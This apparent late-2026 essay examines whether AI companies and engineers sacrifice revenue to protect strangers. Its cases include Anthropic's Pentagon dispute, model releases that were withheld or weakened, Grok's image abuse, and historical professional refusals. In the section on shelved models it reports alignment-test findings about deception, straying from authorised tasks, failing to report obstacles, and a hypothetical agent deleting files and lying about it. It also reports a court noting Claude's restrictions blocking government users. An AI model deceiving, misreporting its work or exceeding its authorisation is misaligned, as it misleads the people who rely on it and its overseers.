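The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* lists the losses that Anthropic's executives predicted when the company sued in March. The head of its public sector business expected to lose more than $150 million a year in defence revenue immediately. The finance chief, Krishna Rao, thought the government's actions could cut 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", mostly by scaring off other customers. One partner had already switched to a rival's model for a Food and Drug Administration project, which removed more than $100 million of expected business, and a financial technology firm had halved a $10 million contract.

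Days earlier, Amodei (2026) had assured customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation did not affect the vast majority of them. The company had good reason to sound calm to its customers and alarmed to a judge, so neither account is a neutral estimate.

Anthropic's later results suggest that the damage was modest. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported revenue of $17 billion for July to September, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year before. A loss of $150 million a year is less than $40 million a quarter, or about 0.2 percent of that quarter's revenue. Price cuts and discounts took away far more, about $600 million between the two quarters. Nobody can know how much Anthropic would have earned without the dispute. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include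 human extinction*, reported that the company still warned investors in October that the fight could cause "significant reputational harm" and lead customers to delay purchases.

The risk looked larger in February. The growth rates Nolan reported imply that Anthropic took in about $4.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so a loss of several billion dollars would have been comparable to a quarter's sales. The amount Anthropic was prepared to risk is better evidence of its motives than the amount it eventually lost.

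Self-interest alone is a poor explanation for Anthropic's refusal. The company did have selfish reasons to refuse. It markets itself as the careful developer, its staff might have left if it gave in, and some customers applauded the refusal. It also had a commercial reason not to let an unreliable product be used on a battlefield. But those gains were uncertain, and the threatened losses were large and three days away. In the litigation, Anthropic said that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded".

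In the same statement, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had also given up several hundred million dollars by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That decision is harder to interpret, because it denied Chinese competitors a useful tool.

### Protection for Americans and for people abroad

The limit on surveillance protected more than 300 million people, most of whom have no dealings with Anthropic. But the company's founders and much of its staff also live in the United States, so a government that watched everyone there would watch them too.

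Amodei's argument for the limit would apply equally to foreigners. He wrote that the government can already buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI could assemble these into "a comprehensive picture of any person's life". Yet he supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence. Anthropic's policy for military customers already allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. Semafor reported that the military used Claude in operations in Venezuela and Iran. When the Pentagon complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in one operation, Amodei confirmed that the company had no objection.

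A promise about Americans does not protect a student in Tehran whose messages an American agency collects in bulk. One reason to treat domestic surveillance differently is that a government that can watch all its own citizens can use the information to jail opponents and stay in power, which it cannot easily do to people in another country. Amodei also believes that democracies need AI to defend themselves against autocracies, so in his view foreign intelligence protects strangers as well as exposing them.

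The limit on weapons does more for people abroad, who are the most likely targets, but it rests on a different kind of reason. Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that today's AI is too unreliable to control them, and he offered to help the Pentagon make it more reliable. If it became reliable enough, and the military added the oversight he wanted, he would no longer object. Until then, the limit could spare civilians from a machine's mistakes.

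Both limits were also hard to police. Wittes (2026), in *The Situation*, supported Anthropic's lawsuit but advised the company to define "mass surveillance" and "lethal autonomous warfare" more clearly. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude, and the limits existed only in the contract, so they depended on the department honoring them.

### The courts and the company that took the contract

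In August 2026 the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising its views on AI and had not given it a fair chance to respond first. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, so its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. The court accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but held that it could not punish Anthropic in this way.

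A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

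The outcome matters to other developers because it will affect how much they lose by refusing. A company that loses only the contract it turned down may need little concern for strangers in order to refuse. If the government can also frighten away its other customers, the company gains many times more by giving in, and it needs many times more concern for strangers to refuse.

Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had "many other vendors to choose from" who had never raised the same objections. OpenAI signed an agreement within hours of the blacklisting, and Google also has a contract. By mid-June the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026). Staff at several companies wrote letters about the military's demands. So far, the Pentagon's move away from Anthropic and its agreements with other companies fit the replacement argument.

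But OpenAI said its contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, and had more safeguards than Anthropic's, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*. Critics were unconvinced. Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* (2026) reported that the wording covered the "unconstrained" collection of Americans' private information but left out public information, although Amodei's main example was data that anyone can buy. Some also feared that the Pentagon could change the autonomous weapons provision at will.

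Within days, Altman admitted that the announcement "looked opportunistic and sloppy". According to City AM's *OpenAI rewrites Pentagon AI deal following backlash*, he promised an explicit ban on intentionally using OpenAI's systems for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". Anthropic's refusal had made the issue public, and OpenAI, which replaced it, then had to offer something similar. The refusal may therefore have done Americans some good even though the Pentagon found another supplier. It did little for foreigners, whom OpenAI's new wording also left out.

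### Models that companies delayed or weakened

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would give its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations, because the model was much better at hacking than earlier ones. The organisations would use it in a programme called Project Glasswing to find and repair flaws in their own software. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear gain in its ability to find them.

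The restriction could protect many outsiders. A small hospital abroad would never get access to Mythos, but it would be safer if the maker of its software fixed a flaw before criminals found it and the hospital installed the update. Anthropic gave up about nine weeks of general sales and offered the government free help, though its revenue still more than doubled that quarter. A selfish company might also have held the model back, because an attack traced to it could have brought lawsuits and new regulation, and because the programme gave the company close ties to important customers.

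On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that sent some risky requests to a weaker model. Three days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Fortune reported that Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against the order. The models returned on July 1. Anthropic may have been right that its safeguards were sufficient, but it resisted as soon as someone else wanted it to hold back for longer.

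OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is weaker evidence of concern for others. The company had planned to release the model in October, but its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said it fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) described more deception and trouble keeping to authorised tasks. Those faults would have hurt paying customers first. A business that uses an AI agent to tidy its files does not want it to delete some of them and lie about it, so OpenAI could have held the model back just to protect its sales. At the extreme, an AI that escaped control would also threaten its developers.

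The delay was also short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. It reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) that the new model did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but more often failed to mention some obstacles that had blocked its work. OpenAI probably lost several weeks of sales of its best model, though it has not said how much they would have been worth.

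Moonshot, a Chinese company, gave up something easier to measure. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data to limit misuse. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent. Moonshot therefore gave up about a sixth of the possible improvement, and the model it released was still far better at hacking than the previous one.

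Removing the material was a sensible precaution because Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights, which it did on November 4. Anyone can run published weights on their own computers, so Moonshot can't watch for misuse or withdraw the model later. Victims of an attack could be anywhere, and most would never be Moonshot's customers. The company may have wanted to avoid blame or keep governments from restricting its models, but it also gave up some ability that legitimate security firms would pay for. It kept its place in the market, and by early December Kimi K3.1 Pro led open-weight models on an index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

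### Grok and the people in the photographs

xAI's handling of its chatbot, Grok, shows what can happen when a company could prevent harm cheaply and the victims have little leverage. In late December 2025, users of Musk's social network X began asking Grok to alter photographs of women and girls so that they appeared in bikinis or less. Grok posted many of the results in public. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that it produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. The people in the photographs did not have to be customers of xAI, or even users of X.

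Musk warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, which put the responsibility on users. The British regulator Ofcom urgently contacted the company in early January 2026. On January 9, X let only paying subscribers generate images through Grok's public replies, but people could still make images for free in the separate Grok app. The British government objected that the change made creating unlawful images a premium service.

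Over the following days, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, Ofcom opened a formal investigation and California's attorney general began another. X announced only after this, on January 14, that it would stop all users, including subscribers, from using Grok to edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. When Reuters reporters tested Grok afterwards, it still sometimes produced sexualised images of people, even when told that the subjects had not consented. Rival chatbots refused similar requests.

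Few decisions in AI require less altruism than blocking these edits. The harm was plain, xAI would have given up little by blocking them, and it could not argue that its main rivals would have allowed them anyway. Musk accused critics of looking for an excuse for censorship, and he may sincerely object to restricting what people can create. xAI imposed a general block only after governments had begun to act.

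### Warning of job losses while selling automation

Companies that warn of mass unemployment would have to give up much more money to act on their warnings. In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent. Two months later, Altman told a Federal Reserve conference that AI would wipe out some kinds of work, such as customer support. Both companies kept selling software that does this work. No leading developer is known to have withheld a product because it would put people out of work.

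The companies have a serious defence. Amodei told Axios that nobody can stop AI's development, but people can still steer it. If the replacement argument holds, one company's refusal to sell the software would save few clerks' jobs, whereas a warning might give governments time to prepare. Withholding the software would also deprive strangers of its benefits. Amodei suggested that governments collect perhaps 3 percent of AI companies' revenue and redistribute it, and admitted that this was not in his own economic interest. In a January 2026 essay, he wrote that developers can also encourage customers to do more with their existing staff instead of cutting jobs.

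Warning of job losses does an AI company some harm, since it invites regulation and makes the company unpopular. But predicting that its software can do half of junior office work is also good advertising. Even if Amodei's forecast turns out to be wrong and more companies hire workers than dismiss them, we should judge his motives by the fact that he believed the forecast and kept selling the software.

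Anthropic could carry out part of his remedy without having to stop anyone else. A 3 percent levy on its third-quarter revenue would have come to about $510 million. The company could set that sum aside for displaced workers without waiting for a law, although rivals that did not would gain a small advantage. Nolan reported that in the same quarter it recorded $2 billion in non-cash charges for a programme that matches its employees' charitable donations. Anthropic can evidently part with money on this scale, but nothing requires those donations to go to the people whose work its customers automate.

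### How long restraint lasted and whether rivals filled the gap

| Decision | How long it lasted | What others did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms | More than nine months so far | OpenAI signed within hours, then tightened its own limits |
| Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview | Nine weeks until a similar model's general release | Moonshot published a capable hacking model seven months later |
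| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Several weeks | Anthropic's best model ranked ahead of the replacement |
| Moonshot removed cyberattack material from training | As long as nobody retrains the published model | Other developers' models could already hack well |

Anthropic has refused the Pentagon's terms for far longer than any company held back a whole model. It could still sell Claude to everybody else while refusing one kind of use, whereas a company that withholds a model gives up all the revenue it could earn and lets rivals catch up. Moonshot's change may also last, because users of the published model would have to train it further to restore what the company left out. In each case, the company kept its main business. Preventing a harm that comes from that business, such as unemployment, would have required a much larger sacrifice.

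Even brief restraint can help if others use the time. If Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend, software makers had until roughly November to fix flaws before similar abilities became common. A nine-week restriction gave them a head start on attackers, but it could not protect organisations that were slower to install the fixes. A few weeks' delay helps a clerk much less if her employer intends to replace her with whichever model is available.

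## Professional ethics among engineers and scientists

In each of those cases, executives decided what their company would do. A profession can give the people who do the work their own reason to refuse, even when their employer wants to go ahead. Doctors have had such a reason for centuries. Many people who build AI call themselves engineers or scientists, but those titles commit them to much less than a doctor's does.

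### What gives a professional duty force

In February 2006 California planned to execute Michael Morales, and two anaesthesiologists had agreed to attend so that a federal judge would allow it. They withdrew shortly beforehand, after learning that they might have to intervene if he woke up. The state could not find another medical professional willing to inject the drugs, and postponed the execution indefinitely. The American Medical Association's code of ethics forbids doctors to take part in executions. The argument that someone else will do the work if one professional refuses failed here because the possible replacements belonged to professions with similar rules.

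A duty like this draws its force from four things:

- Practitioners need a licence, and can lose it by breaking the rules.
- Their duty to patients or the public outranks their duty to an employer.
- Other members of the profession investigate complaints and impose penalties.
- Practitioners can refuse an assignment without losing their livelihood.

Under the decision rule, the threat of losing a licence reduces what someone gains by going ahead. A standard that binds the whole profession also makes each refusal more effective, because the next engineer the company asks is likely to refuse too.

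AI development has a code of ethics, but mostly on paper. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society approved their *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice* as the standard for the field. It allows engineers to serve their employer's interests only when these are consistent with the public interest. But nobody needs a licence to train an AI model, and an engineer expelled by the ACM could carry on working. Miklian and Hoelscher (2025), in *A New Digital Divide?*, call enforcement of such codes weak. AI developers also treat their findings as confidential business information, as the law professor Chinmayi Sharma points out in Fordham University's *Fordham Professor Chinmayi Sharma Imagines a Hippocratic Oath for AI*, so peers would struggle to judge one another's work. And in most of the United States, an employer can dismiss an engineer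 for refusing a lawful assignment.

Sharma (2025) proposes making AI engineering a profession like medicine, with a duty to the public that overrides business motives. An article in Lawfare lists penalties this could involve, including suspension, loss of a licence and lawsuits that hold individual engineers to a malpractice standard. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) wants people who develop AI that directly affects public safety to meet the same licensing standards as its own members. In *AI Advances*, it also asks for AI projects to include a licensed or certified person with the authority to reject how the project is done. NSPE has an interest in these proposals because its members could do some of that work.

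Licensing is better suited to preventing careless work than competent work done for a harmful purpose. A board could discipline an engineer whose targeting software picked the wrong house because she had skipped the tests. It would have no obvious case against an engineer whose surveillance system did what a dictatorship's police wanted, unless the profession had banned such work, as the medical profession did with doctors taking part in executions. Licensing also has a large gap in American engineering, because most states let manufacturers' employees design products without a licence.

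### Whether a code changes what people do

Even without penalties, a code might influence engineers by reminding them of what they owe the public. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested this in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* with 63 students and 105 professional developers. Participants imagined they had just become lead developer at a company. About half read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others read that it was based on the ACM's general code of ethics, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then chose what to do in 11 situations, most based on real dilemmas developers had described online.

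The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, among either students or professionals. One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that cut a diesel car's emissions only when it detected an official test. By the published counts, 21 of the 49 professionals who saw the code said they would write the cheating software, compared with 21 of the 56 who did not see it. Volkswagen's engineers raised objections with managers but did not alert the authorities, and the extra pollution caused an estimated 59 early deaths in the United States alone.

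The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. The comparison group had also read that their company valued ethics, so the test shows only that the code added little to a general appeal to ethics. Some earlier experiments in other fields found that codes reduced unethical choices, while others found no effect.

An unplanned result was more encouraging. None of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen case would have written the software, whereas 12 of the other 44 would have. Students who follow the news may already be more conscientious, so remembering the scandal may not have caused the difference. If it did, engineers might learn more from the story of a past disaster than from a list of principles. But AI developers have few such stories to learn from when the harms have not happened yet.

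Professional norms changed behaviour in an experiment with 132 medical students in Munich (Kesternich, Schumacher and Winter, 2014, *Professional norms and physician behavior*). Before the main task, 37 of the students read a modern version of the Hippocratic Oath and said how important they thought it was for doctors today. In the first four games, students could give up as many as 10 of their 15 tokens to benefit another student or a charity. Those who had read the oath gave up 48 percent of the maximum on average, compared with 33 percent for those who had not.

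In the other eight games, three other participants paid for the benefit. Students who had read the oath provided about 25 percent more of it, although it was worth less than it cost the group. In six of these games, the student who decided also gained from the benefit. The oath commits doctors to putting the patient first but does not mention the people who pay for treatment. A professional norm has to mention outsiders to protect them. An AI engineer as devoted to customers as doctors are meant to be to patients might work harder to help a bank replace its clerks.

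The oath may not work as well in practice. A student could give up at most €5, and the effect was no longer statistically significant in the last three games. Kesternich and colleagues also cite an experiment in which many bank employees became dishonest after researchers reminded them of their profession, though a later attempt to replicate that result with bankers in other regions failed. The Munich findings also don't prove that medicine has better norms than software engineering, because the medical students made choices about real money while McNamara and colleagues asked about imaginary jobs. Still, medical students learn early that doctors are expected to make sacrifices for patients, while software engineers may never have heard anything similar from their teachers or employers.

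### What engineers and product managers feel able to do

Developers often notice when their work could hurt people. In mid-2024, Miklian and Hoelscher surveyed 421 developers in and around Silicon Valley, and 78 percent agreed that technology could unintentionally undermine democratic ideals. More than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. Yet 74 percent said that if they were pressured to build something that would restrict people's freedoms, such as a feature that could be used to spy on citizens, they would build it. The other 26 percent said they would refuse or take the issue to someone more senior.

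The sample was not representative, and the survey grouped complaining to a manager with refusing. If the figures are roughly right, about six people on a team of eight would keep working on the surveillance feature. Miklian and Hoelscher suggest that developers may comply because of pressure at work, a sense of duty or a belief that someone else would do it anyway. Pay may matter too. Andrew Duca, who runs a tax software company, said in IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) that people earning seven figures will "turn your head to a lot of things", while others fear they could not find another job.

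The effect of an engineer's objection depends on how much of the business it challenges. *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 115 software engineers about their ethical concerns and interviewed 21 of them. One found an error that could have made construction cranes unsafe, and his company investigated and corrected it. The same engineer later objected to a feature that would have wrongly denied some homeowners flood insurance. The client told him she did not care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he resigned. Another worked for a payday lender and thought the business itself was wrong. He saw no point in complaining, because he would have been asking the founders to close the company.

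An AI company that sells job-replacing software or surveillance tools would face objections of the last kind. Only 3 of the engineers surveyed mentioned labour displacement, however, compared with 17 who raised military uses. People with ethical concerns chose to take part, so these counts are not a measure of how common each worry is among engineers generally.

Some refusals worked. A developer of hospital software refused to put patients at risk by rushing out an update. He told a manager to discipline or fire him, and the company reconsidered. Two others believed their resignations had ended a project, one because nobody left could finish the software and the other because the client lost confidence. More often, the employer could find a replacement. One contractor who turned down a job wrote that he might have done more good by accepting it and doing it badly.

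Engineers' personal circumstances also affected how free they were to refuse. Savings and supportive parents made refusing easier, while children, medical conditions and debts made it harder. Engineers on American work visas who left or lost their jobs often had to find a new one quickly or leave the country. Even a friendly boss could make people reluctant to object. Only one interviewee worked for a giant technology company at the time, so well-paid researchers at the leading AI companies may be in a stronger position. They have more savings and scarcer skills, but also more valuable shares to lose.

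In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 product managers who used generative AI or built it into products, and surveyed 303 people in product management and related jobs. The managers mostly saw themselves as upholding standards that more senior people had set, although many engineers assume that product managers, who set a team's priorities, have the power to stop a harmful feature. Some managers assumed that another team had already dealt with the risks, and one said he was "just trusting my colleagues have already approved this".

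Spreading responsibility this widely is a form of moral disengagement, even if nobody intends it. The engineer expects the product manager to decide, and the product manager expects the executives to. Directors sit at the top of such a chain, and those in Rose's experiment blamed their duty to shareholders.

More than three-quarters of the people Smith and colleagues surveyed said they or their team were unclear about what responsible use of AI meant, and 37 percent said they lacked incentives for it. One interviewee explained that promotions depended on shipping products. About 80 percent had taken at least one precaution, but these were usually measures that took little effort, such as protecting private data. Only 14 percent had tried to make an AI system misbehave to find its weaknesses. The odds of such testing were about 14 times higher at organisations with a policy on generative AI,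 which does not mean it was 14 times as likely. If 5 percent of people at organisations without a policy did this testing, for example, the same odds ratio would imply about 43 percent at organisations with one.

The policy may not have caused the testing, since a company that already wanted to test its systems might also write a policy. Google funded the research, and a large technology company helped recruit the interviewees but did not see their answers. None of the eight precautions in the survey involved refusing to build something, so a company whose managers took all of them could still sell surveillance software to a government that jails its critics.

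### The physicists and the atomic bomb

The scientists who built the first atomic bombs had more standing than most of these engineers, and knew that their work could kill enormous numbers of strangers. Many had joined because they feared Germany would build a bomb first, which would have endangered their own countries and families. That fear had faded by late 1944, when Allied intelligence concluded that Germany had no serious bomb programme.

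Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. He left the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico at the end of 1944, after learning that Germany had abandoned its effort. The project employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, and he is usually described as the only scientist to quit on moral grounds. Security officials suspected him of spying for the Soviet Union, and he agreed not to tell colleagues why he was leaving. The official explanation was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. Because his colleagues didn't know his real reason, his departure could not encourage them to leave too, and the project continued without him.

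In a 1985 essay, Rotblat recalled several reasons why others stayed. Some were curious to see whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives, or feared for their careers. He thought most had no moral qualms and were content to let other people decide how to use their work. He was hardly a neutral judge of the colleagues he left, but the work did speed up after Germany surrendered in May 1945.

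Opposition was strongest at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which had already finished most of its part of the project. On June 11, 1945, a committee of seven scientists there, led by James Franck, urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place before considering its use against Japan. The Franck Report appealed partly to self-preservation as well as to concern for strangers, relying heavily on the prediction that a surprise attack would start a nuclear arms race that would eventually put American cities at risk.

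Five days later, four physicists who advised the government, including Robert Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton, replied that they saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. They also wrote that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in political and military questions. There is a good argument for that modesty, since elected leaders should decide how to fight a war, but it also allowed the people who best understood the weapon to treat its victims as somebody else's responsibility.

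In July 1945, Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues in Chicago petitioned President Truman not to use the atomic bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Even then, they asked him to consider his moral responsibilities. Oppenheimer would not allow the petition to circulate at Los Alamos. Szilard sent it through official channels, and it reached the War Department's leadership only around August 1, a week after the order to use the bomb had gone out. Truman probably never saw it. The bombs killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki by the end of the year.

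Many scientists at the Chicago laboratory shared the petitioners' concern. When the laboratory polled 150 of them that July, only 15 percent wanted the military to use the bomb in whatever way would be most effective. The most popular choice, with 46 percent, was a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender. That wording was ambiguous enough to include bombing a city, and Compton later treated the result as support for how the bomb was used. Most of the scientists wanted some form of restraint, but they had not agreed on what they would refuse to do, and by then the government no longer needed much from them.

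### Private alarm at Boeing

Boeing's employees had a more personal reason to worry about the 737 MAX, because they and their families might fly on it. Boeing had added software called MCAS that could push the nose down to keep the aircraft from pitching up too steeply. The software relied on a single sensor at a time. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked colleagues whether the design was vulnerable if that sensor failed, but the company kept the design. Faulty sensor readings then helped cause two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

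In February 2018 one Boeing employee asked another, "Would you put your family on a MAX simulator trained aircraft?" and added, "I wouldn't." The colleague wouldn't either. Boeing released these messages in January 2020, with many others in which staff mocked the aircraft and the company's efforts to persuade regulators that pilots needed little new training. The two employees were mainly complaining about the flight simulators, so the exchange does not prove that they foresaw the crashes. But they kept helping to sell airlines training that they would not trust with their own families' lives.

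In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory, emailed the head of the 737 programme to say that, for the first time in his life, he was hesitant about putting his family on a Boeing aircraft. He asked Boeing to halt production because he thought exhausted workers were making mistakes. The company kept the line running. Investigators blamed the crashes mainly on MCAS and how Boeing and others had handled it, rather than on the factory problems that worried Pierson, so a halt might not have prevented them.

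Boeing also had engineers in a role like the one NSPE wants on AI projects. The Federal Aviation Administration authorised them to check designs on its behalf. In a 2016 internal survey that congressional investigators later published, 39 percent of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. An engineer with the power to reject an AI company's dangerous product could face similar pressure, and similar worries about reporting it, if the company also decided the engineer's pay and promotion.

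### The biologists who stopped

Unlike physicists and aircraft engineers, biologists have managed to pause research that they thought might be dangerous. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique known as recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, had planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into bacteria, but postponed the experiment after colleagues objected. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers worldwide to put off certain experiments until they better understood the risks. Nobody is known to have broken the moratorium.

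About 140 people, most of them scientists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what to do next. They agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments, and to keep postponing the most dangerous ones. The US National Institutes of Health issued similar rules as formal guidelines in 1976. Laboratories that broke them could lose their government grants, which gave the agreement some of the force that a licence gives a doctor's duties.

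The scientists at Asilomar had several advantages over today's AI developers in pausing their research. Relatively few laboratories could do the work, most depended on public money, and researchers expected to publish their results, so colleagues would probably notice if someone broke the pause. A delay of several months might mean losing a discovery to a rival, but hardly anyone had a product to sell. Some of the scientists later decided they had exaggerated the danger, which might make a similar pause harder to agree on today.

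The researchers were also in danger themselves. The bacterium they used most often, *E. coli*, normally lives in the human gut, so an escaped strain could have infected them and their families before anyone else. The organisers left biological weapons and the deliberate alteration of human genes off the agenda, although these were the uses most likely to harm people far from the laboratory. The Soviet Union sent scientists to the meeting while it was secretly building a biological weapons programme that would use the new techniques.

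## Employee protest, resignation and whistleblowing

The biologists at Asilomar decided together which experiments to put off. Most people who build AI work for companies that make such decisions. These employees can still make a harmful project harder for their employer to carry out by leaving, refusing to work on it or telling the public what they know.

### How staff can make a project cost more than it earns

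Suppose a surveillance contract would earn an AI company $100 million, and 60 of its researchers say they will leave if it goes ahead. If each departure would cost the company $2 million in delays and recruitment, losing all 60 would cost $120 million. The executives should turn the contract down even if they don't care about the people under surveillance. But if they think only one in ten of those researchers would leave, the expected cost is only $12 million and they will probably sign.

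In the decision rule, staff who behave this way reduce G, the private gain from going ahead. Their concern for strangers can therefore restrain executives who don't share it, on four conditions:

- The company cannot easily replace the people who object.
- Enough of them object to the same thing.
- They find out about the project while there is still time to stop it.
- They can leave or speak up without losing too much themselves.

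AI researchers met most of these conditions in the 2010s. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield 2020) attributed their early successes as activists to scarce talent and a shared culture. People with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year, and researchers knew each other from the same few conferences. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind said in 2019 that the best thing researchers could do was "vote with their feet". In a small British survey that Belfield cites, 16 percent of people working in AI said they had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 percent of all technology workers.

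Researchers have also pressured institutions that did not employ them. In April 2018, 50 researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, because they feared that its new centre with an arms company would develop autonomous weapons. KAIST soon stated that it would not work on such weapons. It may never have intended to, in which case the boycott only led it to clarify its plans.

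### Project Maven

In March 2018, news reports revealed Project Maven, Google's drone contract with the Pentagon. By April, about 3,000 employees had signed a letter asking the company to cancel the contract and promise never to build technology for war. About a dozen resigned. In June, Google said it would not renew the contract and published its AI principles, including the weapons pledge.

The contract was small. The head of Google's cloud business told staff it was worth $9 million, although internal emails show that some at Google hoped such work would eventually bring in $250 million a year. In October, Google also withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, but it also lacked some of the required security certifications, so it may not have been giving up much.

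The protest did less for people living under the drones. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon and Microsoft took over the work. Belfield still thought the protest had at least temporarily interrupted the relationship between the American military and technology companies, and might have complicated it permanently.

In August 2018, Google's staff learned of Project Dragonfly, a secret plan for a censored search engine in China, and wrote another letter. Two of the letter's supporters complained that relying on employees to catch each dubious project was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". Google eventually abandoned Dragonfly too. The biggest protest at Google that year was a walkout by 20,000 employees and contractors in November over how the company handled sexual harassment. It helped end a rule that had forced full-time staff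 to take complaints to private arbitration. Far more people protested about their own workplace than about drone strikes, though walking out for a day also required less sacrifice than resigning.

### The letter that brought Sam Altman back

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Microsoft had offered jobs to all the employees. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

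OpenAI's employees showed more power than any other group of AI employees has, and they used it against a board that said it was acting on the company's mission. Their letter complained that the directors had told executives that allowing OpenAI to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". That can be true for a charity whose duty is to humanity, because if its company is making the world more dangerous, closing the company may be the best way to serve the charity's purpose.

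Staff had a lot of money at stake, because investors had been preparing to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. Many employees may also have believed that OpenAI was more likely than its rivals to develop AI safely, and the board explained so little about its decision that they had few reasons to think otherwise. The episode shows that employees who are united and hard to replace can remove a restraint as easily as they can impose one. Owning shares makes them more likely to remove one, because it gives them a reason to want what investors want.

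### The price of speaking freely

An employee who leaves can usually speak more freely than one who stays, but some companies use money to discourage former staff from speaking. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and that anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused even though he expected to lose equity worth about $1.7 million, or some 85 percent of his family's wealth.

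The employee in the earlier decision-rule example could prevent $2 million of expected harm by quitting. Someone in that position would give up $1.7 million to prevent it only if they valued a stranger's dollar at 85 cents or more. Few participants in the experiments on harming strangers showed nearly that much concern.

Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's earned shares, and released most former employees from the promise. Kokotajlo kept his equity. But the threat had already worked, because people who had signed to protect their shares had kept quiet.

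That June, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published a letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of the thirteen withheld their names. The group asked AI companies to stop forbidding criticism, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board and regulators, and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them because those laws mostly cover illegal conduct, and much of what worried them was legal.

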